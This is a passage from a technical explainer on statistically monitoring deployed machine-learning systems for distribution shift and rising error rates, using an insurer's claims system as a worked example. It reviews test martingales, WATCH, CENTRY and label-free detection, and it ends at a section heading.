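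In the example, a component's rating is the probability that its hidden state is above zero. The belief about the dataset has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so zero is two standard deviations below the mean and the rating is 0.977. The hardware and model have ratings of 0.011 and 0.036, both below their limits of 0.2. The dataset's rating determines which of three responses applies.

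| Dataset rating | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Leave the configuration unchanged |
| Above 0.3 and up to 0.9 | Disable a poorly documented source and use an approved one |
| Above 0.9 | Also require two independent approved sources to agree before a confident answer |

CENTRY therefore selects the strictest response. The example assumes that this intervention changes the dataset state to 0.3 times its old value, minus 0.55, plus some random variation. The mean becomes 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.40, and the standard deviation becomes 0.195. The predicted rating falls to 0.02, which would return the dataset to the lowest tier.

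The fall to 0.02 follows from the assumed effect of the intervention, so it isn't evidence that the intervention works. The predicted probability of another confident answer without sources is 3.9%, almost the same as the 4% before the incident, and the example gives no figure for what would have happened without intervention. Many interventions could also be unnecessary. If one such answer always triggered the strictest response, a normally functioning assistant would trigger it about 40 times in 1,000 similar questions.

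A rating of 0.977 is the probability that an unobserved number is above zero. It doesn't mean that the answer has a 97.7% chance of being harmful, and it doesn't include the size of the possible loss. To use the ratings with the expected-loss rule, an organisation would first have to establish how they relate to actual harm.

### CENTRY's guarantees and missing tests

Banerjee and Raju prove 28 theorems about CENTRY but have not tested it on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. They state that the guarantees depend on assumptions that each organisation would have to verify. Some of these assumptions would be very hard to meet.

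One theorem limits the probability that any component will exceed its risk budget over a given period. CENTRY estimates the probability that each component will exceed its budget at each step, and these estimates must not be too low by more than a known margin. If the estimates plus the margin add up to at most δ, the probability of any violation is at most δ. Suppose the insurer wants a 95% probability that all three components will stay within budget for 30 daily steps. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among 90 combinations of component and day leaves 0.056% for each, or about one in 1,800. The insurer would have to show that the estimates are accurate at that level, although the component risks are never observed.

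Another theorem gives an upper limit on the average time CENTRY takes to detect a lasting increase in risk. Its proof assumes that the new pattern of behaviour is known and that CENTRY uses it correctly from the moment the change begins. An insurer whose claims system deteriorates for an unknown reason would not know the new pattern.

Attributing the risk to a component is also difficult because different causes can produce the same behavior. If the claims system starts refusing more hail claims, the cause could be a lack of hail claims in the training data or a fault in a new model version. CENTRY can learn to distinguish them from a database of earlier cases whose causes people have established. An insurer would need enough cases that resemble its own failures.

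Banerjee and Raju propose degrading the data while keeping the model and hardware the same, then checking whether the dataset rating rises and the others stay stable. They also propose comparing CENTRY's interventions with other policies and with no intervention. Until someone reports such results, repeated random samples are a sounder basis for changing a claims system's tier, because they measure its actual mistakes.

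## Detecting change in a stream of decisions

Reviewers who rely on random samples can detect a change in the claims system only when they review the next sample, which may be a month later. A monitor can instead check every new claim and raise an alarm as soon as the stream stops resembling the reference set. Checking this often makes false alarms much more likely unless the statistical test accounts for the repeated checks.

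### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Suppose the insurer compares each day's claims with its reference set, using a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% within a month (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 97% within a year.

Pooling all the data so far and testing the total each day doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated yes-or-no outcomes. They calculated a lower limit for the true rate of "yes", using a standard formula that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. This held at any single sample size, but when they recalculated the limit as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

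The insurer could divide a total error probability of 1% among the days, for example by giving day i a share of 6/(π²i²). The false alarm probability would then be 0.6% for the first day's test and about 1 in 22 million for the test a year later, when only a very large change would raise an alarm. The tests are stricter than they need to be because the method doesn't account for how much data successive tests share.

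### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale avoids this waste by accumulating evidence the way a gambler accumulates wealth. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on the conformal p-value of each new claim. If the claims are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bets are fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change.

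A simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth after each claim by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is between −1 and 1. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, which pays off when p-values are small, meaning that the new claims look unusual. Over evenly spread p-values, the factor averages exactly 1. If the p-values fall close to 0, each claim multiplies the wealth by about 1.5, and it passes $100 after 12 claims. If every p-value is 0.25, the factor is 1.25 and it takes 21 claims.

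The insurer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance of this ever happening without a change:

P(wealth ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c.

No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stops on reaching $100, which happens with probability q. The gambler's expected wealth is at least 100q but can't exceed the starting $1, so q is at most 1%. This limit covers the monitor's whole lifetime, however often someone looks at the result.

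The calculation requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier p-values. This holds if the monitor adds every new claim to the reference set before it ranks the next one, because the p-values of exchangeable claims are then independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same limit for any bet whose factor never increases with the p-value and averages at most 1. One family of such bets has the factor (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), which is 1.5 − p when λ is 2/3. When λ is 1, the factor is 2 − 2p, and p-values near 0 raise the alarm after only seven claims, but a single p-value of 1 reduces the gambler's money to zero.

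A test martingale can detect a change even when no single claim is remarkable. Suppose hail claims have the highest anomaly scores in a large reference set, and the hailstorm raises them from 2% to 20% of intake. A fifth of the claims then have p-values below 0.02 and the rest are spread between 0.02 and 1, so the average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.41. If wealth is at its starting value when the storm hits, the bet 1.5 − p would typically raise an alarm after about 130 claims, which is less than 20 minutes of intake.

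### Contaminated reference sets and long quiet periods

Adding every new claim to the reference set keeps the p-values independent, but it also gradually hides a change. Suppose the reference set has 200 claims when the change happens, and later claims have an average p-value of 0.25 when compared with those 200. Once 200 later claims have joined the set, half of it is the same kind of claim as the new ones, and the average p-value rises to 0.375. After 1,800 have joined, the average is 0.475, close to the 0.5 of an unchanged stream. The effect is worst when the change comes early, because the reference set is still small.

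A separate problem is that a long quiet period delays the alarm when a change does come. Although a fair bet keeps the average wealth at $1, it usually makes an individual gambler poorer. Someone who starts with $1, gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75 cents left. With the bet 1.5 − p, wealth typically shrinks by about 4.4% per claim while nothing changes, and a few extremely lucky sequences keep the average at $1. After one ordinary day of 10,000 claims, the gambler would have about 10⁻¹⁹⁶ dollars. If the hailstorm came the next morning, the alarm would take about 12,600 claims, more than a day's intake, instead of 130.

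Practical methods therefore vary the bet, and many can stop betting altogether. But a method that has stopped betting takes time to detect a change and start again.

### Conditional martingales

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) prevents contamination by comparing every new case with the same fixed reference set. But a fixed set is slightly unrepresentative. With 1,000 reference claims, new claims from an unchanged stream could easily have an average p-value of 0.49 instead of 0.5. A gambler who found the best bet against this small bias would turn $1 into $100 after roughly 7,700 claims, giving the insurer a false alarm in less than a day.

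Their solution is to tax the bets. For a bet of size η, between −1 and 1, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ[η(p − 0.5) − |η|w],

where w is a limit on how far the reference set's proportions are likely to be from the true ones, and κ is a constant that keeps the result from becoming negative. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a standard formula gives a w of 0.043. A bet then gains on average only if the average p-value is below 0.457 or above 0.543. The hailstorm's 0.41 would qualify, but a milder change with an average of 0.47 would not. With 9,999 reference cases the tax falls to 0.014, and the milder change becomes detectable.

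The tax also weakens the guarantee slightly, because w may be too small if the reference set is unrepresentative by chance. If the alarm level allows a 5% false alarm probability and w is large enough with 95% confidence, the overall probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

#### Changes after a long quiet period

Fixing the reference set doesn't prevent losses during quiet periods. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured these losses using scores from a bell curve whose centre later moved up by one standard deviation. Shaer and colleagues' method took a median of 24 cases to detect the change when it came at the start, and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal cases.

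The method adjusts its bets based on past results and is designed to do as well as the best constant bet. That is a poor standard when the change comes late, because any constant bet large enough to profit after the change loses money throughout the period before it. Shaer and colleagues limit these losses by cancelling very small bets and by not betting during a warm-up period. However, the right settings depend on when the change will come, which is unknown.

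Liu and colleagues instead divide the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each keeps its money in cash until its turn. The gambler who starts at case s receives a share of

ln 2 × [1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)],

and the shares add up to 1, so the false alarm guarantee still holds. The gambler who starts just after 4,000 normal cases has only about 1/400,000 of the money, but has lost none of it. With the simple bet 1.5 − p and p-values near 0, this gambler would reach $100 within 44 cases. Someone who had been making that bet from the beginning would need about 458. In the actual method, each gambler spreads its money over many combinations of cash, bets on low p-values and bets on high ones. Combinations that do well gain weight automatically, so the user has no betting settings to choose.

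The new method detected changes 2.0 to 4.2 times faster than Shaer and colleagues' method on simulated data when the change came after 4,000 cases. On ImageNet photographs, where heavy corruption began after 8,000 clean images, it was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster. With 1,000 reference images, for example, the median delay was 51 images instead of 245. The new method had little advantage when simulated changes came immediately, the case for which the older method was designed.

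Liu and colleagues prove that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its worst-case detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change. Classical methods control only the average time between false alarms. Their delay therefore need not depend on when the change occurs, but they may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

The amount of computing is a more practical obstacle for the insurer, because it grows slightly faster than the square of the number of cases. Liu and colleagues report a timing for 12,000 cases, little more than one day's claims. A month's 300,000 claims would need over 600 times as much computing. The insurer would have to monitor a sample or restart the method regularly, and each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

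#### An exact correction for reusing the reference set

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the tax with an exact calculation. Nine reference scores divide the number line into ten gaps. Without a change, the first new score is equally likely to fall in any gap. If it falls in the highest one, that gap is probably wide, so the next score has a 2/11 chance of falling there and a 1/11 chance for each of the others. In general, with n reference cases, the chance that new case number t falls in gap j is

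(1 + number of earlier new cases in gap j) / (n + t).

Bets with odds set by these probabilities are exactly fair. If an alarm is raised when wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, with no extra allowance for an unlucky reference set. This limit applies to the average over reference sets, whereas Shaer and colleagues' limit holds for any given reference set whose proportions are within w of the true ones.

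Kuang and Xia also address changes that leave the average p-value at 0.5. If the insurer starts to receive more very small claims and more very large ones, the two effects can cancel out, and a bet on the average misses the change. Kuang and Xia therefore add a second bet on whether scores move away from the middle of the reference set. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two bets preserves at least half the winnings of the better one. According to the paper, the second bet and the combination both detected these symmetric changes, while Shaer and colleagues' method almost never did within the period tested. In all the simulations that Shaer and colleagues had designed, the bet on the average also reached 80% detection sooner than their method.

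The exact correction also has a drawback. The signal fades as the probabilities adapt to new cases, including those from after a change. With 1,000 reference cases and a change at the start, the average gain from a given bet falls to about half its initial size after 1,000 new cases and a tenth after 9,000. Kuang and Xia prove that with a fixed number of reference cases, every method that works for all distributions has an upper limit on its chance of detecting a given change, no matter how many new cases arrive.

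### WATCH: adapting to some changes and diagnosing others

These methods will detect many changes that the insurer already knows about or doesn't need to act on. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) is designed to adapt to mild covariate shift and to raise an alarm only about changes it can't adapt to. Its main martingale needs a label for every case, because the score is typically the difference between the system's prediction and the true value. For the insurer, this could be the difference between the amount paid and the amount due.

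WATCH adapts by giving more weight to reference cases whose inputs have become more common. The weighted p-value for a new case is the share of the total weight that belongs to cases scoring at least as high, including the new case itself.

Suppose drivers under 25 make up 10% of the reference set but 40% of new claims. Each of their reference claims gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and every other reference claim gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Suppose also that 20% of the young drivers' reference claims and 2% of the others have errors at least as large as a new claim's. The new claim's ordinary p-value is about 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, but its weighted p-value is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%. If only the mix of drivers has changed, the weighted p-values are spread evenly, and the gambler can't profit from them.

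A second martingale uses only the inputs, not the labels. When it rises above a threshold, WATCH stops adding cases to the reference set and starts estimating the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. Together, the two martingales also suggest the cause of a change.

| Martingale on inputs | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
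| Rises | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Stays low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The court ruling on flood damage would fall in the last row. The diagnosis can be wrong when two changes coincide. If the insurer began selling to young drivers in the month of the ruling, both martingales would rise, and WATCH would attribute the change to the new customers. An alarm can also mean that the weights are inaccurate, because the main martingale jointly tests whether the weights are accurate and whether concept shift is absent.

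Vladimir Vovk's earlier paper *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) splits the evidence in another way. One martingale compares each case only with earlier cases that have the same label, and the other uses only the labels. Their product is a valid test of exchangeability, so an organisation can see how much of the evidence comes from a change in how common each outcome is and how much from a change in the cases within each outcome. This method also needs labels.

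#### Results and a correction to the theory

Prinster and colleagues tested how WATCH adapts to change using data from a US survey of medical spending, altering the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The system's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, so no alarm was needed. On average over 200 runs, an ordinary martingale still raised one, while WATCH adapted and made its intervals narrower. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, WATCH raised no alarm when some of the images became slightly or moderately brighter, but it did when most became much brighter.

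They also measured how quickly the methods detected concept shift on three datasets, including one on bicycle rentals and one on the properties of superconductors. They compared the methods with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for a rise in error. The table gives the average delay, measured in cases. In the "ever" columns, the methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, while in the "average" columns they only keep the average time to a false alarm at 20,000 cases or more.

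| Dataset | WATCH, ever | Ordinary martingale, ever | Error test, ever | WATCH, average | Error test, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter standard, WATCH detected change three to five times as fast as the error test. It was no faster than an ordinary martingale, so the benefit of the weights is that they avoid unnecessary alarms. Under the looser standard, WATCH lost most of its speed advantage over the error test and had none on the bicycle data, although the paper describes it as significantly faster. The looser standard would also be a poor fit for the insurer, which receives 20,000 claims in two days.

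The first four versions of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which states that weighted p-values are independent when the assumed kind of shift is correct. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three cases, where each p-value was valid but the third depended on the second. They added an assumption, called bag sufficiency, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. A stream of claims violates this assumption if one hail claim makes the next claim more likely to be for hail, because the most recent claim then matters more than the others. The assumption holds automatically for the covariate shift that WATCH tests for, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

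### Harmful and harmless change

A change that WATCH can adapt to may still cause harm. In the example with young drivers, the share of claims with errors at least as large as the new claim's rises from 3.8% to 9.2%, yet WATCH raises no alarm because the new mix of drivers explains the rise. Its prediction intervals would widen as a warning, but an insurer that simply pays the predicted amount would make more large errors.

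Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the error rate, or another measure of loss, by more than a tolerance the user sets. The arrival of dented-door claims from the competitor's customers would be a harmless shift, since the system decides them correctly.

1. From a labelled sample taken before the system goes into use, calculate an upper limit on its error rate.
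2. As labels arrive, calculate a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. This limit has to hold at all times together, so that repeated checks do no damage.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The test assumes the cases are independent but allows the stream to keep changing in any way. Labels may arrive late or in batches, but this will delay the alarm.

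In tests, a network that reads handwritten digits handled some kinds of altered images well but not slightly shifted ones, although people would probably find these the easiest to read. For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm. A monitor designed to detect any change could have raised an alarm in all these cases.

The insurer's low error rate makes the test harder to use. If a sample of 1,000 claims contains five mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate with 97.5% confidence is about 1.2%. Even with the tolerance set to zero, the test couldn't reliably detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.5% to 1%. Labelling 10,000 claims with the same error rate would lower the limit to about 0.66%.

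#### Monitoring the current error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also reacts slowly to late changes because it uses the average error rate since the start. If the insurer's system made 0.5% mistakes for 100 days and 1.5% afterwards, the average would take another 100 days to reach 1%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate instead. After each labelled decision, they multiply the wealth by

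1 + λ(z − r),

where z is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, r is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. If the error rate never exceeds r, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method needs a label for every decision it monitors, but it makes no assumption about the kind of shift and doesn't require independent cases.

Suppose the insurer uses the limit of 0.75% that separates its highest risk tier from the rest, and the error rate rises to 1.5%. The bet that Timans and colleagues recommend is about 0.51. Each wrong decision multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each correct one by 0.996, so the wealth takes about 1,950 labels to grow from its starting value to 100. At 1,000 random reviews a month, that is about two months. If the error rate rose only to 1%, it would take about 12,800 labels, or more than a year.

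The recommended bet is zero while the observed error rate is below the limit, which protects the wealth in quiet periods. After a change, the bet stays at zero until the observed rate climbs above the limit, and under Timans and colleagues' approximate formula, the worst delay grows with the length of the quiet period. Setting the bet from only the most recent cases shortens the delay but makes the estimates less stable.

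The method was tested on photographs gradually replaced by images of house numbers, satellite images from later years than the training data, and measurements from ship turbines as they wore down, with a 10% chance of a false alarm allowed. In the photograph and satellite tests, it had the shortest detection delays of the methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms. A plain average of the errors reacted sooner but raised false alarms.

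### Monitoring with few labels

Adjusters can label only a small share of the claims, but the insurer has the inputs for all of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels and a few true labels to correct its guesses. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

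guessed rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − guessed rate) on labelled cases.

For example, suppose the second model judges that 2.0% of 15,000 unlabelled claims were wrongly decided. On another 1,000 claims that adjusters have checked, it judges that 1.6% were wrongly decided, when only 0.5% were. Subtracting this overestimate of 1.1 percentage points from 2.0% gives an estimate of 0.9%. The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the second model is, so the method can offer the same kind of guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

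A poor second model reduces the benefit. The method can adjust how much it relies on the guesses. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the best setting reduces the variance of the estimate by about 94% of the squared correlation between guessed and true errors, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a 23% reduction. The insurer may struggle to achieve even this, because its errors are rare and a second model may be inaccurate on the same claims.

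Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the acceptable level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800, so the unlabelled cases shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160. In a test on a small question-answering language model, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. The choice of second model mattered more. When the method adjusted how much it relied on that model's guesses, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is far more lenient than 1%, and stricter limits would lengthen the delays.

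### Monitoring without labels

Zhang and colleagues also describe methods by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) and Schirmer and colleagues (2025) that estimate harm without any labels after deployment. These methods can also limit false alarms, but only under assumptions that are hard to check without labels, such as assumptions about how well calibrated the monitored system is. They also tend to need many cases. In the test with noisy images, Schirmer and colleagues' method had still not raised an alarm when the experiment ended, well after the error rate had passed the acceptable level.

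Test martingales on inputs alone need no such assumption because they don't test for harm. An insurer could run one on all 10,000 daily claims and have adjusters label extra random claims whenever it raises an alarm. This would detect the hailstorm or the new customers earlier than a monthly sample would. The test would miss the court ruling, so the insurer would still need to label some random claims in months without an alarm.

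## What fails when the monitored system changes

The limits on false flags depend on new cases resembling the reference set. AI systems and their surroundings change, and new mistakes often result from these changes. It is therefore largely true that the guarantees for flags lapse when an organisation needs them most, but this is not true of the guarantees for alarms.

### Why flags lose their guarantee and alarms keep theirs

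A small change weakens the guarantee for flags without destroying it. Suppose a share ε of the correct decisions comes from a new source and the rest still resemble the reference set. At a cut-off of t, the false alarm rate is at most

(1 − ε)t + ε,

since at worst the monitor flags every claim from the new source. With ε at 1%, a rate of 5% can rise only to 5.95%.

The false discovery rate is much more fragile. In the earlier example with 9,999 reference claims and 50 perfectly separated mistakes, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged about 55 claims, five of them falsely. If 100 correct claims from a new source also outranked the whole reference set, it would flag about 166 claims, 116 of them falsely. About 70% of the flags would then be false, instead of the intended 10%.

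Systems also go through stable periods. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found no drift in a hospital model's performance over almost six months. Within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, however, an earlier version of the same model was raising alerts for more than twice the share of patients it had before. Change can also be harmless, as with the arrival of the dented-door claims, and then the insurer loses the guarantee when it has no special need of it.

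Alarms also depend on this assumption, but they are designed to detect when it fails. A test martingale's guarantee covers only the time before a change. An alarm doesn't make the flags reliable again, so until the insurer has a suitable new reference set, it can use the p-values to rank claims but not to limit false flags.

### What label shift does to a risk tier

Calibrated probabilities also stop being accurate, and under label shift the error is easy to calculate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a decision with a given score is wrong are

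odds(wrong | score) = π/(1 − π) × P(score | wrong)/P(score | right),

where π is the share of all decisions that are wrong. Under label shift π changes, but the last fraction stays the same because right and wrong decisions each receive the same scores as before.

If π rises from 0.5% to 2%, the first factor rises from 0.00503 to 0.0204, so all the odds increase by a factor of 4.06. A stated probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 4.06 gives 0.214, so the true probability is 0.214/1.214, or 17.6%. The table shows the effect on a $2,000 payment under the earlier rule, which passes payments below 1% and stops those above 90%.

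| Stated probability | True probability | Tier assigned | Correct tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.47% | 1.9% | Pass | Review |
| 5% | 17.6% | Review | Review |
| 75% | 92.4% | Review | Stop |

The second row matters most because it covers so many claims. In the earlier calibration table, isotonic regression gave every claim with a score of 0.4 or 0.5 a 0.47% chance of being a mistake. About 4,500 claims a day have those scores, and after the shift they would contain 84 of the day's 200 mistakes. The monitor would pass all of them without review, even though reviewing them would cost about $90,000 and prevent $168,000 in losses.

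If the insurer knows the new error rate, it can correct the probabilities without refitting anything. It can estimate this rate from a random sample of labels, or from the scores alone if it is sure that the change is a label shift. Before the shift, 48% of wrong decisions and 4.8% of right ones scored 0.6 or higher, a total of 503 claims a day. At an error rate of 2% there would be about 568, and the insurer could infer the new rate from that count. However, 65 extra hail claims with high scores would produce the same count even if the system decided all of them correctly, and the insurer would wrongly quadruple its estimate of the error rate.

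### Two claims offices

Without labels, a monitor can't detect a rise in the error rate if the system's inputs and decisions stay the same. In an extreme case, two offices use the same claims system, receive the same mix of claims, and get the same decisions. Then a court in one office's region narrows the legal meaning of storm damage, which makes 150 of that office's daily approvals wrong. Its error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, while the other office's stays the same.

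A monitor without labels has access only to the claims, the decisions and whatever it can calculate from them, such as anomaly scores or the system's uncertainty. All of these have the same distribution in both offices, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either, no matter how good the detector is or how much of this data it has. If its chance of a false alarm in the unchanged office is 1%, its chance of detecting the change in the other office is also 1%.

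*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument in general form. If the distribution of the inputs doesn't change, neither does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them. The paper also reports a test in which pure concept shift moved none of its indicators in either of two domains. This result checks the software more than it supports the theory, because changing only the right answers leaves the indicators' inputs exactly as they were.

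The argument has two practical limits. Real rule changes often leave traces in the data, as when customers hear of a ruling and start describing damage differently. The insurer also has information that the monitor lacks, since its lawyers can read the judgment and could ask adjusters to check storm claims. If half of the storm approvals had become wrong, ten chosen at random would include at least one mistake with a probability of 99.9%, while ten files from the whole intake would probably include none.

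#### Assumptions that replace labels

Estimating harm without labels therefore requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls the estimation infeasible without one. The simplest assumption is that no concept shift has occurred. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives this as an example of a condition under which predictions of declining performance can be reasonably reliable.

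With that assumption, the insurer can carry old error rates over to a new mix of claims. For example, the system might decide 2% of young drivers' claims wrongly and 0.33% of all others. If young drivers' share of claims rises from 10% to 40%, the overall error rate should rise from 0.5% to 1.0%. The insurer could predict this doubling before it had any new labels. But Dolin and colleagues point out that in practice people usually can't verify the assumption without testing it explicitly, and that test requires labels.

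D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), instead tracks how much models disagree about unlabelled cases. It aims to raise alarms only for harmful shifts, and the paper proves that it can under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes. No such assumption covers the two offices, because the models would disagree equally in both.

### Fixed and moving reference sets

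If an insurer keeps the same reference set, harmless changes will eventually look alarming. Replacing old claims in the set with recent ones can hide harm that develops slowly.

Suppose anomaly scores follow a bell curve and drift upwards by 0.005 standard deviations a day. At a cut-off of 5%, a monitor with a fixed reference set would flag 57% of claims after a year. A monitor that used the last 30 days of claims would flag about 5.9%. That rate would not grow, because the reference claims are on average only about two weeks older than the new ones. The moving set is clearly better if the drift comes from inflation in repair costs, but it hides a year's deterioration if the claims system is slowly getting worse at reading photographs.

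Filling the moving set only with decisions that reviewers have found correct would keep mistakes out of it. But at 1,000 random reviews a month, collecting 9,999 correct decisions would take ten months, so summer claims would be compared partly with winter ones. Using only the latest month's 995 correct decisions would keep the set current, but with so few decisions the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would usually flag nothing.

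The insurer could also use both kinds of set, a moving one for daily flags and a fixed one for a slower check, and get labels for a random sample whenever the two diverge. A divergence shows that the claims have changed, and the labels show whether the decisions have become worse.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach leaves the reference set alone and adjusts the cut-off. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for prediction intervals. Applied to flags, the method changes the cut-off a after each claim:

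aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here α is the target rate of false flags, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged claim t and reviewers found the decision correct, and 0 otherwise. With α at 5% and γ at 0.005, each false flag lowers the cut-off by 0.00475, and every other claim raises it by 0.00025.

The guarantee comes from adding up these steps. After T claims, the average rate of false flags is

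α + (a₁ − aₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T.

The cut-off can't fall below −γ, because once it reaches zero or less, the monitor flags nothing and the next step raises it. The average flag rate is therefore at most α + (a₁ + γ)/(γT). For a starting cut-off of 0.05 and one day of 10,000 claims, the bound is 5.11%. The bound holds for any sequence of claims, however much they change, so the claims don't need to be exchangeable.

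A monitor that flagged every claim on one day and none on the next 19 would also meet this long-run average of 5%. More importantly, the limit doesn't restrict how many mistakes the monitor misses. If several hundred dented-door claims arrived in one morning with scores above the whole reference set, 11 false flags would push the cut-off below zero, and it would stay close to zero as long as those claims kept coming. The monitor would flag mostly harmless claims and pass a wrong decision with a p-value of 0.01, which it would normally flag.

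The method also requires quick confirmation of whether each flag was false. If reviews take days, the insurer could count all flags instead, but the monitor would then respond to a real increase in mistakes by lowering its cut-off, much as a moving reference set comes to treat slow harm as normal. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, raise the related objection that many methods for continually updating models control only average performance over long periods and don't protect against sudden drops. They propose running a separate monitor alongside such a model.

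### Weighted detection with little data

Weighted p-values, which WATCH also uses, adapt to covariate shift by giving more weight to reference claims that resemble the new ones. According to Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, this can leave too little usable data to detect anything. If W is the total weight of the reference claims and w is the new claim's weight, the smallest possible p-value is

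w/(W + w).

In the earlier example, young drivers made up 10% of the reference set and 40% of new claims, which gave each of their claims a weight of 4. With 1,000 reference claims, the smallest p-value for a young driver is 4/1,004, or 0.4%, compared with 0.1% without weights. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could flag a claim with a p-value of 0.4% only if it flagged at least about 400 of 10,000 claims in total.

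The loss can be summarised by the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 500 instead of 1,000. If young drivers had been only 1% of the reference set, ten old claims would have to represent 40% of the new ones. The effective size would then be about 61, and the smallest possible p-value for a young driver would be 3.8%.

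The standard remedy is to randomise the p-value, so that a young driver's claim that outranks the whole reference set gets a random value between 0 and 0.4%. This removes the lower limit but makes the result depend partly on chance. At a cut-off of 0.05%, the monitor would flag even the most extreme claim only about one time in eight.

Hennhöfer and Preisach instead use a weighted version of the smooth curve from the nonconform package. They tested the options on nine datasets, each split at random 20 times, with 5% anomalies and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The table shows the share of anomalies found on five of these datasets.

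| Dataset | Reference cases | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, randomised | Weighted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 41.7% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing found the most anomalies on the small datasets, and its average share of false flags was never far above the target. The weighted ranks have a finite-sample guarantee, which the smoothed p-values lack. This guarantee does not hold with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because weighting can break the positive dependence that its proof requires, so the experiments used a procedure by Ying Jin and Candès designed for weighted p-values.

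The results are less informative about distribution shift than they appear, because the splits were random and left little shift for the weights to correct. The table mainly shows how much weighting worsens results when it isn't needed. The small test sets also contained few anomalies (about three in WBC). The candidate detectors included COPOD and ECOD, which don't give valid conformal p-values, and on WDBC the selection step chose COPOD in 11 of the 20 trials.

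In their paper on nonconform, Hennhöfer and colleagues include a demonstration with a deliberate covariate shift, in which weighting brought the false discovery rate back under control. They also note that weighting cannot help when the reference set contains nothing like the new cases. The claim about the delivery drone in the greenhouse is an example, because the reference set has no similar claims to give more weight to.

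### Updates to the monitored model

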